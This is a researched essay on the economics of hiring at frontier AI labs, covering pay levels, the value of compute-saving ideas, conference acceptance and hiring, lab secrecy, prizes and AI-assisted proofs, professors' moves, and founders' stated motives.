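The firmest recent figures come from Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent just over $1.7 billion on its 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026). Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that this was $107,000 per employee each month. About $1.1 billion of the total was stock. The rest, about $450,000 per employee at an annual rate, went to salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

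These averages include lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. They measure what the company spends on employees, which can differ greatly from what employees gain, because companies generally record a stock award at its value on the day they grant it. Anthropic's valuation has risen about 24-fold since March 2025, so an employee who received $1 million of stock then could now own stock worth more than $15 million, even after the company issued many new shares to investors.

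As Anthropic has grown, its staff costs have shrunk relative to revenue, from more than twice revenue in 2023 to 15% in the first nine months of 2026. It now spends more than five times as much on compute as on staff.

American H-1B visa applications show the base pay for some jobs. Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore* summarizes about 80 Anthropic positions from a six-month period. Base pay for a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that covers both new researchers and senior executives, ranged from about $134,000 to $1.38 million. Only two positions paid more than $1 million. The applications leave out bonuses and equity and cover only foreign employees who need an H-1B visa.

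OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, based on figures the company had given investors. Employees have had chances to sell their shares. In October 2025 more than 600 of them sold shares worth about $6.6 billion, or roughly $11 million each, as 宁明亮Seerning recounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026). Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. When Anthropic arranged a similar sale in April 2026, its employees were reluctant to sell, presumably because they expected the price to rise.

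### Offers nobody can confirm

The largest pay figures come from the summer of 2025, when Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally invited researchers to join a new "superintelligence" laboratory. Sam Altman of OpenAI then said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. 세계일보's *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전* reports that Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta, also denied getting a $100 million signing bonus. But Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that very large offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value the researchers would create.

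Altman and Meta may have been describing the same offers, since four years of salary, bonuses and shares can add up to $100 million without any signing bonus of that size. OpenAI also had reason to overstate the figure, because a huge one makes Meta look desperate and its recruits look greedy, while Meta had reason to understate it so that the next candidate would not expect as much.

| Amount | What it describes | How well established |
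|---|---|---|
| $322,000 per quarter | Anthropic's average cost per employee | Company filing |
| $1.38 million a year | Base pay for one position at Anthropic | Visa application |
| About $1.5 million a year | Average stock pay at OpenAI | Press report of figures given to investors |
| $100 million | Signing bonuses from Meta | Claim by a rival, denied by Meta |
| Over $200 million over several years | Meta's package for Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI models team | Press report; Pang took the job |
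| $250 million over four years | Meta's offer to the co-founder of a startup | Press report |
| Up to $1.5 billion | Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch | Press report; Tulloch refused |

The largest reported pay packages have the weakest evidence behind them. They may still be accurate, because companies rarely file individual contracts with anyone, which makes even true figures hard to confirm. But a reported total usually assumes that the employee stays for the whole contract and earns every bonus, and sometimes that the share price rises sharply. Some contracts also require employees to repay part of a signing bonus if they leave early.

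The price of a deal for a whole team can also be mistaken for one person's pay. Technology companies have recently hired startups' founders and best engineers while paying the startups to license their technology, which avoids the delays of an ordinary takeover. Google paid $2.7 billion in such a deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company, and rehired its two founders, who had previously worked at Google. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* describes Google's similar $2.4 billion deal with the startup Windsurf as an offer to its chief executive, Varun Mohan, but the money covered a license and a whole team.

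Ordinary employees may get little from these arrangements. Investors usually have first claim on the license fee, and the staff who stay own options in a company that has lost its leaders. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

### Moving from lab to lab

Andrew Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years, joined OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In 2025 Meta made him an offer that the Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion. According to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), that total depended on the highest possible bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price. Meta called the newspaper's description inaccurate. Tulloch turned the offer down but rejoined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount.

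By September 2026 Tulloch was leaving again. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had waited until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant. Two days later, *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (InternetUA, 2026) reported that he would join Anthropic and work on making models more efficient to train and run.

Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026, and went to Meta that August, as Fried reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). Meta has reportedly hired five of Thinking Machines' founding members. The company had raised $2 billion in 2025.

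High pay seems to attract researchers better than it keeps them. In the year to August 2026, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to an analysis of LinkedIn profiles that 宁明亮Seerning cites. Its loss rate, about 19%, was the highest of the four frontier labs in the analysis. Anthropic, which publicly refused to match Meta's pay, increased its research staff by about 150%. Small differences in these figures mean little, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles and the analysis identified researchers by keyword. Anthropic may also not have needed to match Meta's offers, because its valuation was rising so fast.

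### Why one researcher can be worth $100 million

*The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, offers a general explanation of why a few people in some occupations earn vastly more than others who are almost as good. This happens when both customers do not regard several mediocre performers as a substitute for one excellent one and the best performer can serve a huge market at little extra cost. A singer, for example, needs about the same effort to record a song for a thousand listeners as for a hundred million. As the market grows, most of the extra money goes to the singers people like best, even if they are only slightly better.

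A lab can apply an improvement in how it trains its models to all of its chips at once, so the same improvement is worth more to a lab with more compute. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion a year on compute and a researcher finds a way to do the same work with 2% less. That saves the lab $100 million a year. At a university group that spends $5 million a year on compute, the same idea would save $100,000.

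A slightly better researcher is also worth much more to the lab. Saving 2.2% of the compute budget instead of 2% is worth another $10 million a year, and that value grows as labs buy more chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 2% saving would be worth nearly $800 million a year.

The lab should not pay the full $100 million, though, because it cannot know in advance who will find the improvement. If a new employee has a one in four chance of finding it, the expected saving is $25 million. If somebody else at the lab would have found it six months later, only half of the first year's saving is due to the new employee, which leaves $12.5 million. But the improvement may keep saving money for years.

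The researcher's pay depends on what other employers would offer. If a second lab has a $3 billion compute budget, the same 2% is worth $60 million there, and the larger lab has to pay only a little more than that. If both have $5 billion, they may bid the pay up to nearly the full $100 million. 宁明亮Seerning points out that a lab also considers what it would lose if a rival hired the researcher. Its offer can then exceed what the researcher would save, for the same reason that firms in a contest spend heavily to avoid losing.

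Few people have the experience the labs want. A recruiter quoted by 세계일보 estimates that between 1,000 and 2,000 people worldwide can both develop and deploy a large general-purpose AI model. Much of what they know never appears in papers, such as which training data made a model worse and which promising experiments failed. Zuckerberg argued that this kind of research needs the smallest group of people who can keep the whole system in their heads. If he is right, ten inexperienced engineers cannot replace one experienced researcher, which meets Rosen's condition about substitutes.

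### How much progress comes from ideas

These valuations are based on the assumption that ideas can save a lot of compute. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. By Epoch's figures for Nvidia's H100, $100 million worth of these chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a year.

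Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models' test scores with the compute used to train them to calculate how much of the improvement came from better software. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a lab that is one month ahead in its methods needs about 14% less training compute than its rivals for an equally good model, which saves roughly $140 million on a training budget of $1 billion.

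In the same essay, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and did not conclude that labs could manage with brilliant people and few chips. Researchers need many experiments to find which ideas work, and some ideas help only at a large scale. A final model trained with little compute can therefore depend on experiments that used much more. The estimate also covers all gains in training efficiency, including those from better data, so a few star researchers don't deserve all the credit.

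### Does this pay distort science?

Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay that Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier first published in *Nature*, argues that technology companies are paying for a myth long told by programmers, that of the "10x engineer" who achieves as much as ten colleagues. Sanders and Schneier respond that important science is usually the work of teams. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011, which found that papers with more authors had greater influence, and similar findings about Nobel laureates and other highly cited scientists.

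Sanders and Schneier also worry about universities losing their most promising young researchers. According to a 2025 study they cite, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Universities do research out of curiosity and can criticize companies independently, and both become harder if these young researchers leave. Sanders and Schneier want universities to raise pay for students and junior researchers, limit pay for stars, and build public alternatives such as Apertus, an openly available Swiss language model.

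The employment records support part of this complaint. Researchers who join industry publish about 65% fewer papers, so other scientists learn less from them. But universities employed about three times as many AI researchers around 2020 as in the early 2000s, and still produced most of the papers. Universities may still be losing their best researchers, which a headcount would not show.

The argument about teams is less convincing. Larger teams may write more influential papers because important problems attract more people and money. An exceptional person can also be worth more in a team. One reader of Schneier's blog replied that soccer is a team sport too, yet a player like Cristiano Ronaldo makes his teammates more effective. In the compute example, the researcher's idea is worth $100 million only because thousands of other people built the chips, the data centers and the rest of the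 model.

Sanders and Schneier call the spending misguided if its purpose is to speed up science. The companies mainly want to make money and keep up with their rivals, so the spending could make sense for them and still harm science. So far, Meta has released competitive models again but lost as many research scientists as it hired.

### Pay and compute go together

A researcher who joins a frontier lab usually gets much higher pay and far more compute at the same time. An employment record shows the new salary, but not how many chips the person can use or whether a smaller salary would have been enough to attract them. The comparison of people who changed jobs doesn't separate the effects of pay and compute either, because those who moved between universities got neither a lab's pay nor its compute.

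Better records of chip use would be of limited help in determining whether pay or compute attracts researchers. If a researcher's value depends on the size of the compute budget, the labs with the most compute can also afford the highest pay, so pay and compute will rise together whether researchers care about money, compute or both. The breakthroughs of 2012 and 2017 don't separate the two either, because each made large amounts of compute more useful and AI researchers more valuable.

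The records contain a hint that researchers don't choose jobs on pay alone. Those under 30 who left universities went most often to the sectors that include software and internet companies, although banks and hedge funds also pay well. But technology companies may have had more openings. Sanders and Schneier mention research suggesting that industry jobs that let scientists publish can attract them with salaries about 20% lower than jobs that don't. So researchers trade pay for other things they value, and a similar study could measure how much salary they would give up for more compute.

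A lottery for chips would provide stronger evidence about whether compute attracts researchers to industry. Suppose a public program had enough chips for only half of the university researchers who applied, and chose among them at random. If the winners were less likely to leave for industry, compute must have been part of the attraction. But a university grant might give them only a few hundred chips, so nobody could be sure how they would choose between a higher salary and the tens of thousands of chips available at a frontier lab.

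## Conference papers, citations and prizes

Researchers also want the respect of other researchers, and payroll records can't show how much. Accepted papers, citations and prizes are records of that respect. Companies use these records when they hire, so the records can help show whether esteem draws people to the labs or whether the labs buy it.

### How researchers earn standing

Scientists give credit to whoever publishes a discovery first, and little to anyone who finds it later. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, draws on the sociologist Robert Merton to describe the rewards, most of which are not money. Later researchers cite the discoverer's work, respected institutions offer jobs, and a few people receive a Nobel Prize late in their careers. To earn these rewards, scientists have to disclose their results quickly.

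Computer scientists publish much of their most prestigious work at conferences rather than in journals. Reviewers score each submission, and an editor decides whether to accept it. Companies such as Amazon and Google have listed a publication record as a preferred qualification in job advertisements for research scientists.

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched 150,000 people who had written computer science papers to their online professional profiles. They focused on six "top firms": Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Of the people who finished a doctorate in 2005, 5% worked at one of these companies three years later, and 26% held tenure-track posts, which are university jobs that can become permanent. For those who finished in 2020, the shares were 11% and 15%.

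Researchers were half a percentage point more likely to get a first job at a top firm for each AI paper they had published before graduating, an increase of about 7% on the usual rate. Papers in other areas of computer science predicted university jobs instead. But someone who already wants to work at Google may write AI papers for that reason, so these patterns alone don't show that the papers helped people get the jobs.

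### What one accepted paper is worth

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading AI conferences, publishes both accepted and rejected submissions with their reviews and decisions, which makes a natural experiment possible. ICLR's editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 out of 10 and rejected most of those below 5. The outcome was hard to predict for papers in between. In 2014, NeurIPS, a similar conference, sent some papers to a second editor, who rejected 60% of those the first had accepted.

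Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. To test whether acceptance led people to move to top firms, they excluded anyone who had worked at one the year before. Their main estimates use 50,994 yearly records, which cover nine years of each person's career for about 5,700 people.

Accepted and rejected authors were quite different to begin with. The most common score on an accepted author's paper averaged 6.3, against 4.0 for a rejected author's. The economists therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who had looked likely to succeed. If p is the estimated chance of acceptance, each rejected author counts as

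p/(1 − p)

people. Someone with an 80% chance counts four times, and someone with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. The economists chose the estimates so that the reweighted group matched the accepted authors' averages for age, sex, education, earlier jobs, publications and two measures of the reviewers' scores.

They then compared how the two groups' employment changed, much as Akcigit and colleagues did with earnings. Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points one year after the conference and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years.

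The next table gives the average effect after the conference, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Position in the year before the conference | Effect on working at a top firm (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside the top firms | 4.4 | 1.5 to 7.2 |
| Students and postdocs | 5.7 | 1.2 to 10.3 |
| Employees of other companies | 4.2 | −1.6 to 9.9 |
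| Other university researchers | 1.7 | −0.2 to 3.6 |

The evidence is clearest for students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). They have short records, so an employer can learn a lot about them from one more paper.

The causal claim holds only if, without the decision, accepted authors' careers would have followed the same path as those of rejected authors with similar backgrounds and scores. The two groups' employment at top firms moved together in the three years before the conference, but the reweighting was designed to achieve that. Accepted papers also still scored 0.38 points higher on average, a small difference in quality. If editors noticed promise that the scores missed, and recruiters noticed it too, the estimate is too high. But authors can take a rejected paper to another conference, so the estimate may understate the value of publishing a paper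 at all.

Accepted authors might also update their online profiles more often, but Miserocchi and colleagues found that they were no more likely to report any full-time job.

### Recruiters at the conference

Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which lets them run a booth and hold recruiting events. Having a paper accepted raised a student or postdoc's chance of joining a sponsor within three years by about 10 percentage points. Most of this increase came from the top firms, which sponsor the conference almost every year, so the increase doesn't show that meeting recruiters made the difference.

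Smaller sponsors provide a better test because they don't sponsor the conference every year. Acceptance raised a student's or postdoc's chance of joining one of that year's smaller sponsors within a year by about one percentage point, but had no such effect on moves to companies that sponsored the conference only in the year before or after. Personal contact therefore seems to matter a little, but most of the effect probably comes from the accepted paper itself.

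Men and women benefited in different ways. Three years after an acceptance, male students and postdocs were 9.4 points more likely to work at a top firm, but no more likely to hold a tenure-track post. For women, the chance of a tenure-track post rose by about 7 points within two years, while the chance of working at a top firm showed no lasting increase. Universities may have been trying harder to hire women in a field with few of them. Women may also have preferred university jobs, or received fewer offers from companies. The profiles show only the jobs people took, so they can't separate these explanations. The comparison also included only 728 women, against 2,354 men.

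The experiment shows that respect from other researchers helps a person get hired by a rich company, but not that people join a company because other researchers admire it. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list of top firms, although Google DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet.

### Fewer papers, more citations

Companies hire researchers for their papers, but those researchers then publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who moved to top firms with others who moved to tenure-track posts. Five years later, the first group's yearly output had fallen by 57% relative to the second. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. Security and robotics had some of the largest falls, which leaves fewer independent researchers to check whether commercial systems are safe.

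By a rough calculation, the public loses 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year. These figures could be too high if researchers write more papers than usual to attract offers just before they move, or too low if the people companies hire would otherwise have become more productive every year.

The papers that companies do release attract a lot of attention. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200,000 AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers published in 2015, those written entirely by company researchers were 74% more likely than purely academic papers to be in the most cited tenth five years later. Industry teams also produced 25 of the 2022 models on a list of notable language and vision models, while academic teams produced two.

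Academic papers were more novel than industry papers. Liang and colleagues measured novelty by how unusual a combination of work a paper cited, so a paper that combined Bayesian statistics, neural networks and chest X-rays scored highly. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. Academic papers were still more novel, and industry papers more cited, after adjustments for team size, subfield and the authors' earlier success. The adjustments reduced the citation gap by about 30%.

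Citations are an imperfect measure of esteem. Anyone who uses a company's model or compares a new one with it will probably cite it, whether or not they admire the science. Company researchers also cite other companies' papers more often than the number of those papers would predict, while academics favor academic papers less strongly. A paper with a novel list of citations does not necessarily contain a new idea.

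Companies may get more citations because they hire the best researchers or because they give researchers more resources. Miserocchi and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Researchers who moved to top firms became more likely to publish AI papers in the most cited tenth, compared with those who took tenure-track posts. But companies can choose to release only their best results. The measure also leaves out researchers whose papers had no citations that year. That group grew among those who moved to firms, so their results may look better than they would if everyone were counted.

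### The price of publishing

Stern tried to measure what scientists will give up for the freedom to publish. This is hard because the best scientists can get both high pay and freedom. Suppose one biologist has offers of $100,000 from a secretive company and $75,000 from one that allows publishing, while a less accomplished biologist has offers of $60,000 and $45,000. If the first takes the job with freedom and the second takes the job without it, the company that allows publishing pays $15,000 more, even though both biologists face a 25% pay cut for the right to publish.

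Stern avoided this problem by surveying postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and comparing the offers made to the same person. Companies that allowed publishing offered 25% less pay on average. The result also held when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities. The study, published in its final form in 2004, used a small sample from a single field.

Companies also benefit from allowing publishing, because scientists who take part in open research learn of new discoveries earlier. If this makes a company more productive, it can afford to pay them more. The 25% discount therefore suggests that the scientists' desire to publish lowered their pay by more than any share of that gain raised it.

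Some researchers want to publish more than others do. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering and found that some were unwilling to give up publishing. In an earlier survey, 1,400 life scientists varied widely in the price they put on it. A secretive lab can therefore hire mainly people who don't mind secrecy.

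A frontier lab can also afford to compensate researchers for giving up the right to publish. If publishing is worth a 25% pay cut, a researcher who would accept $300,000 with that right would want $400,000 without it. The extra $100,000 is small compared with the pay packages labs have offered the recruits they most wanted.

### Why secrecy has not cost the labs their standing

Rivals could build on the transformer because Google had published its design. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding the size, training data and training methods of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. De Agostini (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale*, citing an article in The Atlantic, that what labs still publish tends to concern safety more than the abilities of their most advanced models. Brad Carson, who chairs a political committee backed by Anthropic, says former academics have sent him policy papers that their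 new employers, which he did not name, would not let them publish.

By Merton's account, labs that hide their methods should lose credit. They have not, partly because other researchers can judge a model by using it. A biologist who kept a discovery secret would give others nothing to evaluate, but a lab can sell access to a model, and thousands of outsiders will test it within days.

Labs also benefit from reputations that their employees earned elsewhere. A famous professor's papers remain public after the professor joins a company. This benefit may shrink over time, because researchers who join straight after a doctorate may publish too little for outsiders to judge them. Other employers would then have to rely on the lab's name, which would make a job at a well-known lab even more attractive to young researchers.

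Scientists sometimes object successfully when a company withholds its code. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, without releasing the code. Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the work. The company released the code for academic use in November.

### Nobel prizes and famous proofs

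Work on AI won two Nobel prizes in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield shared the physics prize for early research on neural networks, most of which they did at universities in the 1980s. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize with David Baker, a university biochemist. Hassabis and Jumper won for an earlier version of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and has produced more than 200 million predictions.

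The chemistry prize better shows how a company's resources can help researchers win esteem. Jumper took over the AlphaFold team six months after finishing his doctorate, and Google supplied the people and compute. But DeepMind had published the winning version's method and code, so the prize isn't evidence that scientists will honor secret work in the same way.

In late 2026 the labs earned a different kind of recognition by solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In September OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A single agent would have needed about 100 years. In October OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who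 had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

A computer can check such proofs line by line, so mathematicians can accept them without trusting the company or knowing how it trained the model. Checking who deserves the credit is much harder. Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a harder version, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

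A second dispute concerned OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. Such complaints could hurt a lab's reputation among the people it wants to recruit. Mathematicians who fear losing credit for an unfinished idea may stop discussing it with people at the labs or using the labs' tools to work on it.

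People can also get credit for work that a model began. In October an internal Anthropic model found a proof that two standard assumptions about the difficulty of computing problems are false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof, then published the result under their own names and acknowledged the model's part. This gives academics a reason to work with a lab without joining it.

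### Prizewinners and professors who moved

Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, after nearly nine years. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, had left Google for OpenAI the day before (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Jumper praised DeepMind but did not say why he chose Anthropic or what his new job would be.

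Jumper's last work at Google was on AI coding tools, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. 宁明亮Seerning reports that Google had also moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects in the past year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, Google's vice president for science research, said the science team had broadened its work without changing direction. Still, the AlphaFold team did not stay together after the Nobel Prize, and Google assigned a laureate to a product where it was trying to catch up with rivals.

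In July Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the most prestigious award in mathematics and minutes later announced a move to OpenAI's safety division. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, describes this as part of a wider movement that now reaches economics, philosophy and public policy. Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who had already published economic models of AI risk and AGI, joined Anthropic in 2026. Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago joined Google.

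The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and De Agostini says the true number is probably higher. The count includes everyone it found there, not just those who left universities in 2026. It is also much smaller than the roughly 400 AI researchers who would leave American universities for industry each year at the 2021 rate. But losing a department head or a leading supervisor affects many other people's work.

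Many of those who moved, including Jones, Korinek, Imas and Tsimerman, are on leave and can return if the new job disappoints them. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* reports that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He says it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

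Before ChatGPT, large labs often let established academics keep a part-time university post. Some professors told Fortune (2025) that such arrangements had become rarer, while others had seen no change. If more academics have to choose between a lab and a university, universities will lose the teaching as well as the papers of those who leave.

### Does esteem attract people or follow money?

Researchers can earn esteem before companies pay them, as Hinton did in 2012. ICLR authors likewise had their papers accepted before the top firms hired them. In these cases, though, researchers admired a person or an idea, which the company then paid to acquire.

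The companies gained most of their scientific standing after they had spent heavily. 宁明亮Seerning cites figures showing that academic labs independently built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but fewer than 10% in the 2020s. The models had become too expensive for universities, and the citations and attention went to those who could pay. The Navier–Stokes proof also required an enormous amount of computation, whatever human ideas contributed to it.

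People who move to the labs often mention the same resources. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined DeepMind, wanted the data, compute and budget needed for safety research on frontier models. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing faculty to labs that offer compute, data and the prospect of a lucrative share offering, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). If researchers go where the resources are, the most admired ones will gather at the richest labs even if nobody cares about a lab's reputation.

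Researchers who join a commercial lab may attract others. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, said that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become a running joke among academics. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that most people on one floor at MIT had some idea of working at the company in the future. Casper, who has vowed never to work for a large technology company, thinks this prospect can narrow what researchers study and recommend even before they get an offer. A friend in Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some tie to industry, so a lab job may also bring standing outside science.

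Some academics have chosen not to work at AI labs. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Their refusal suggests that scholars can still earn their peers' esteem without a lab job, though a few refusals don't show how many others would accept one.

Jumper, Tsimerman and the economists announced their moves by July 2026, before OpenAI published its first solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September. The published proofs therefore cannot have attracted them, although the recruits may have known of unpublished progress.

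The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry offers a cleaner test of whether prestige itself attracts researchers, because it raised DeepMind's standing among scientists without giving the company much money or any more chips. Economists could compare job applications to DeepMind and to other labs before and after the announcement, separately for biologists and other researchers. If more biologists applied to DeepMind while pay and compute followed their earlier trends, prestige itself would have attracted them.

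## What researchers, founders and the public say

Most explanations of why people join AI labs come from the people who joined them. They know things about their motives that payroll records and publication lists don't show. But they also want to look good to colleagues, employers and the public, and they may not fully understand their own reasons.

### The motives people give

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* discusses money first. Some researchers get offers that are hard to refuse, and others want equity in a lab before it goes public. But top researchers also say they care about compute, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. One recruiter said the motivation was partly money and "some ego about changing the world."

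Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* that large clusters of chips had mainly helped labs run many experiments at once, so a university could still compete with Google. By 2017, he wrote, researchers could combine hundreds of chips to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle. Anyone who wanted to run the largest experiments had to work somewhere that could pay for them.

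Some researchers told Axios that they feared their skills would soon lose value. They want to earn as much as they can now, because they will have less bargaining power if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. The labs that pay best are also trying hard to automate this work, so researchers who join them out of this fear may help to make their own skills less valuable. But one researcher staying away would hardly slow the labs down.

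Others emphasize what AI could do for people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Big Technology (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025) that he had no interest in building websites during the dot-com boom and wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth." His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could cure in most cases a few years later. Amodei often cites faster medical progress as a reason to build powerful AI.

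Many founders also say they want to make AI safer by building it before someone less careful does. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." In the same email, an early plan for OpenAI, Altman proposed that a nonprofit own the technology and that its researchers get "startup-like compensation if it works."

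An anonymous source told Axios that Amodei worries about recruits who come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. The claim rests on that one source, and it makes Anthropic look principled. But the worry is reasonable, since Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold in 20 months. Interviews may not do much to identify these recruits, because applicants who mainly want the money have a strong incentive to talk about the mission.

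### Surveys of doctoral students

Surveys can reduce this problem by asking people about their preferences where employers won't see the answers. In a 2010 study, *A taste for science?*, Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about the careers they wanted and what they valued in a job. Students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities, and less about independence, publishing and recognition from other scientists.

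Roach and Sauermann later followed 854 doctoral students and asked them more than once how attractive they found an academic career. About 80% were interested at the start, but only 55% stayed interested. The decline came from changes in students' own preferences, not from the shortage of university jobs, so some people who leave universities for companies would probably have left even if professorships had been plentiful.

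Both studies support the idea that pay and resources attract people to industry. They also suggest that companies tend to hire the scientists who care least about academic esteem, which may be why the labs' secrecy has deterred so few recruits. But both studies predate ChatGPT and cover many fields, so they don't show how much today's AI researchers care about pay or compute.

### The mission as a recruiting tool

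A lab can sincerely believe in its mission and also use it to recruit. In December 2015 Musk complained about a draft of OpenAI's founding announcement, writing that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his own version, he wrote that the pay was lower than others would offer, and that he hoped the goal would matter most to the best people in the field.

OpenAI used openness in the same way. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that for the time being, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes." Two years later, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, called the moral high ground "our biggest tool." To keep it, he wanted OpenAI to try to remain a nonprofit, work harder on safety, and be seen to serve other researchers.

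Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice whether or not it mattered to them, and that rivals may then overestimate its importance.

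### What the founders wrote in private

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' private messages public. OpenAI published some of them itself to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. Both sides chose messages that helped their case, so the published messages are not a fair sample. But the founders wrote most of them without expecting the public to read them.

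In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company in which Musk would initially hold a majority of the equity. That September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the proposed structure could give Musk sole control of AGI, and that they had not objected because they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" influence their decisions. They also told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

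The admission is unusually good evidence about motives because it was embarrassing and could have lost them their main donor. It shows that money influenced them and that they cared about who would control AGI. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

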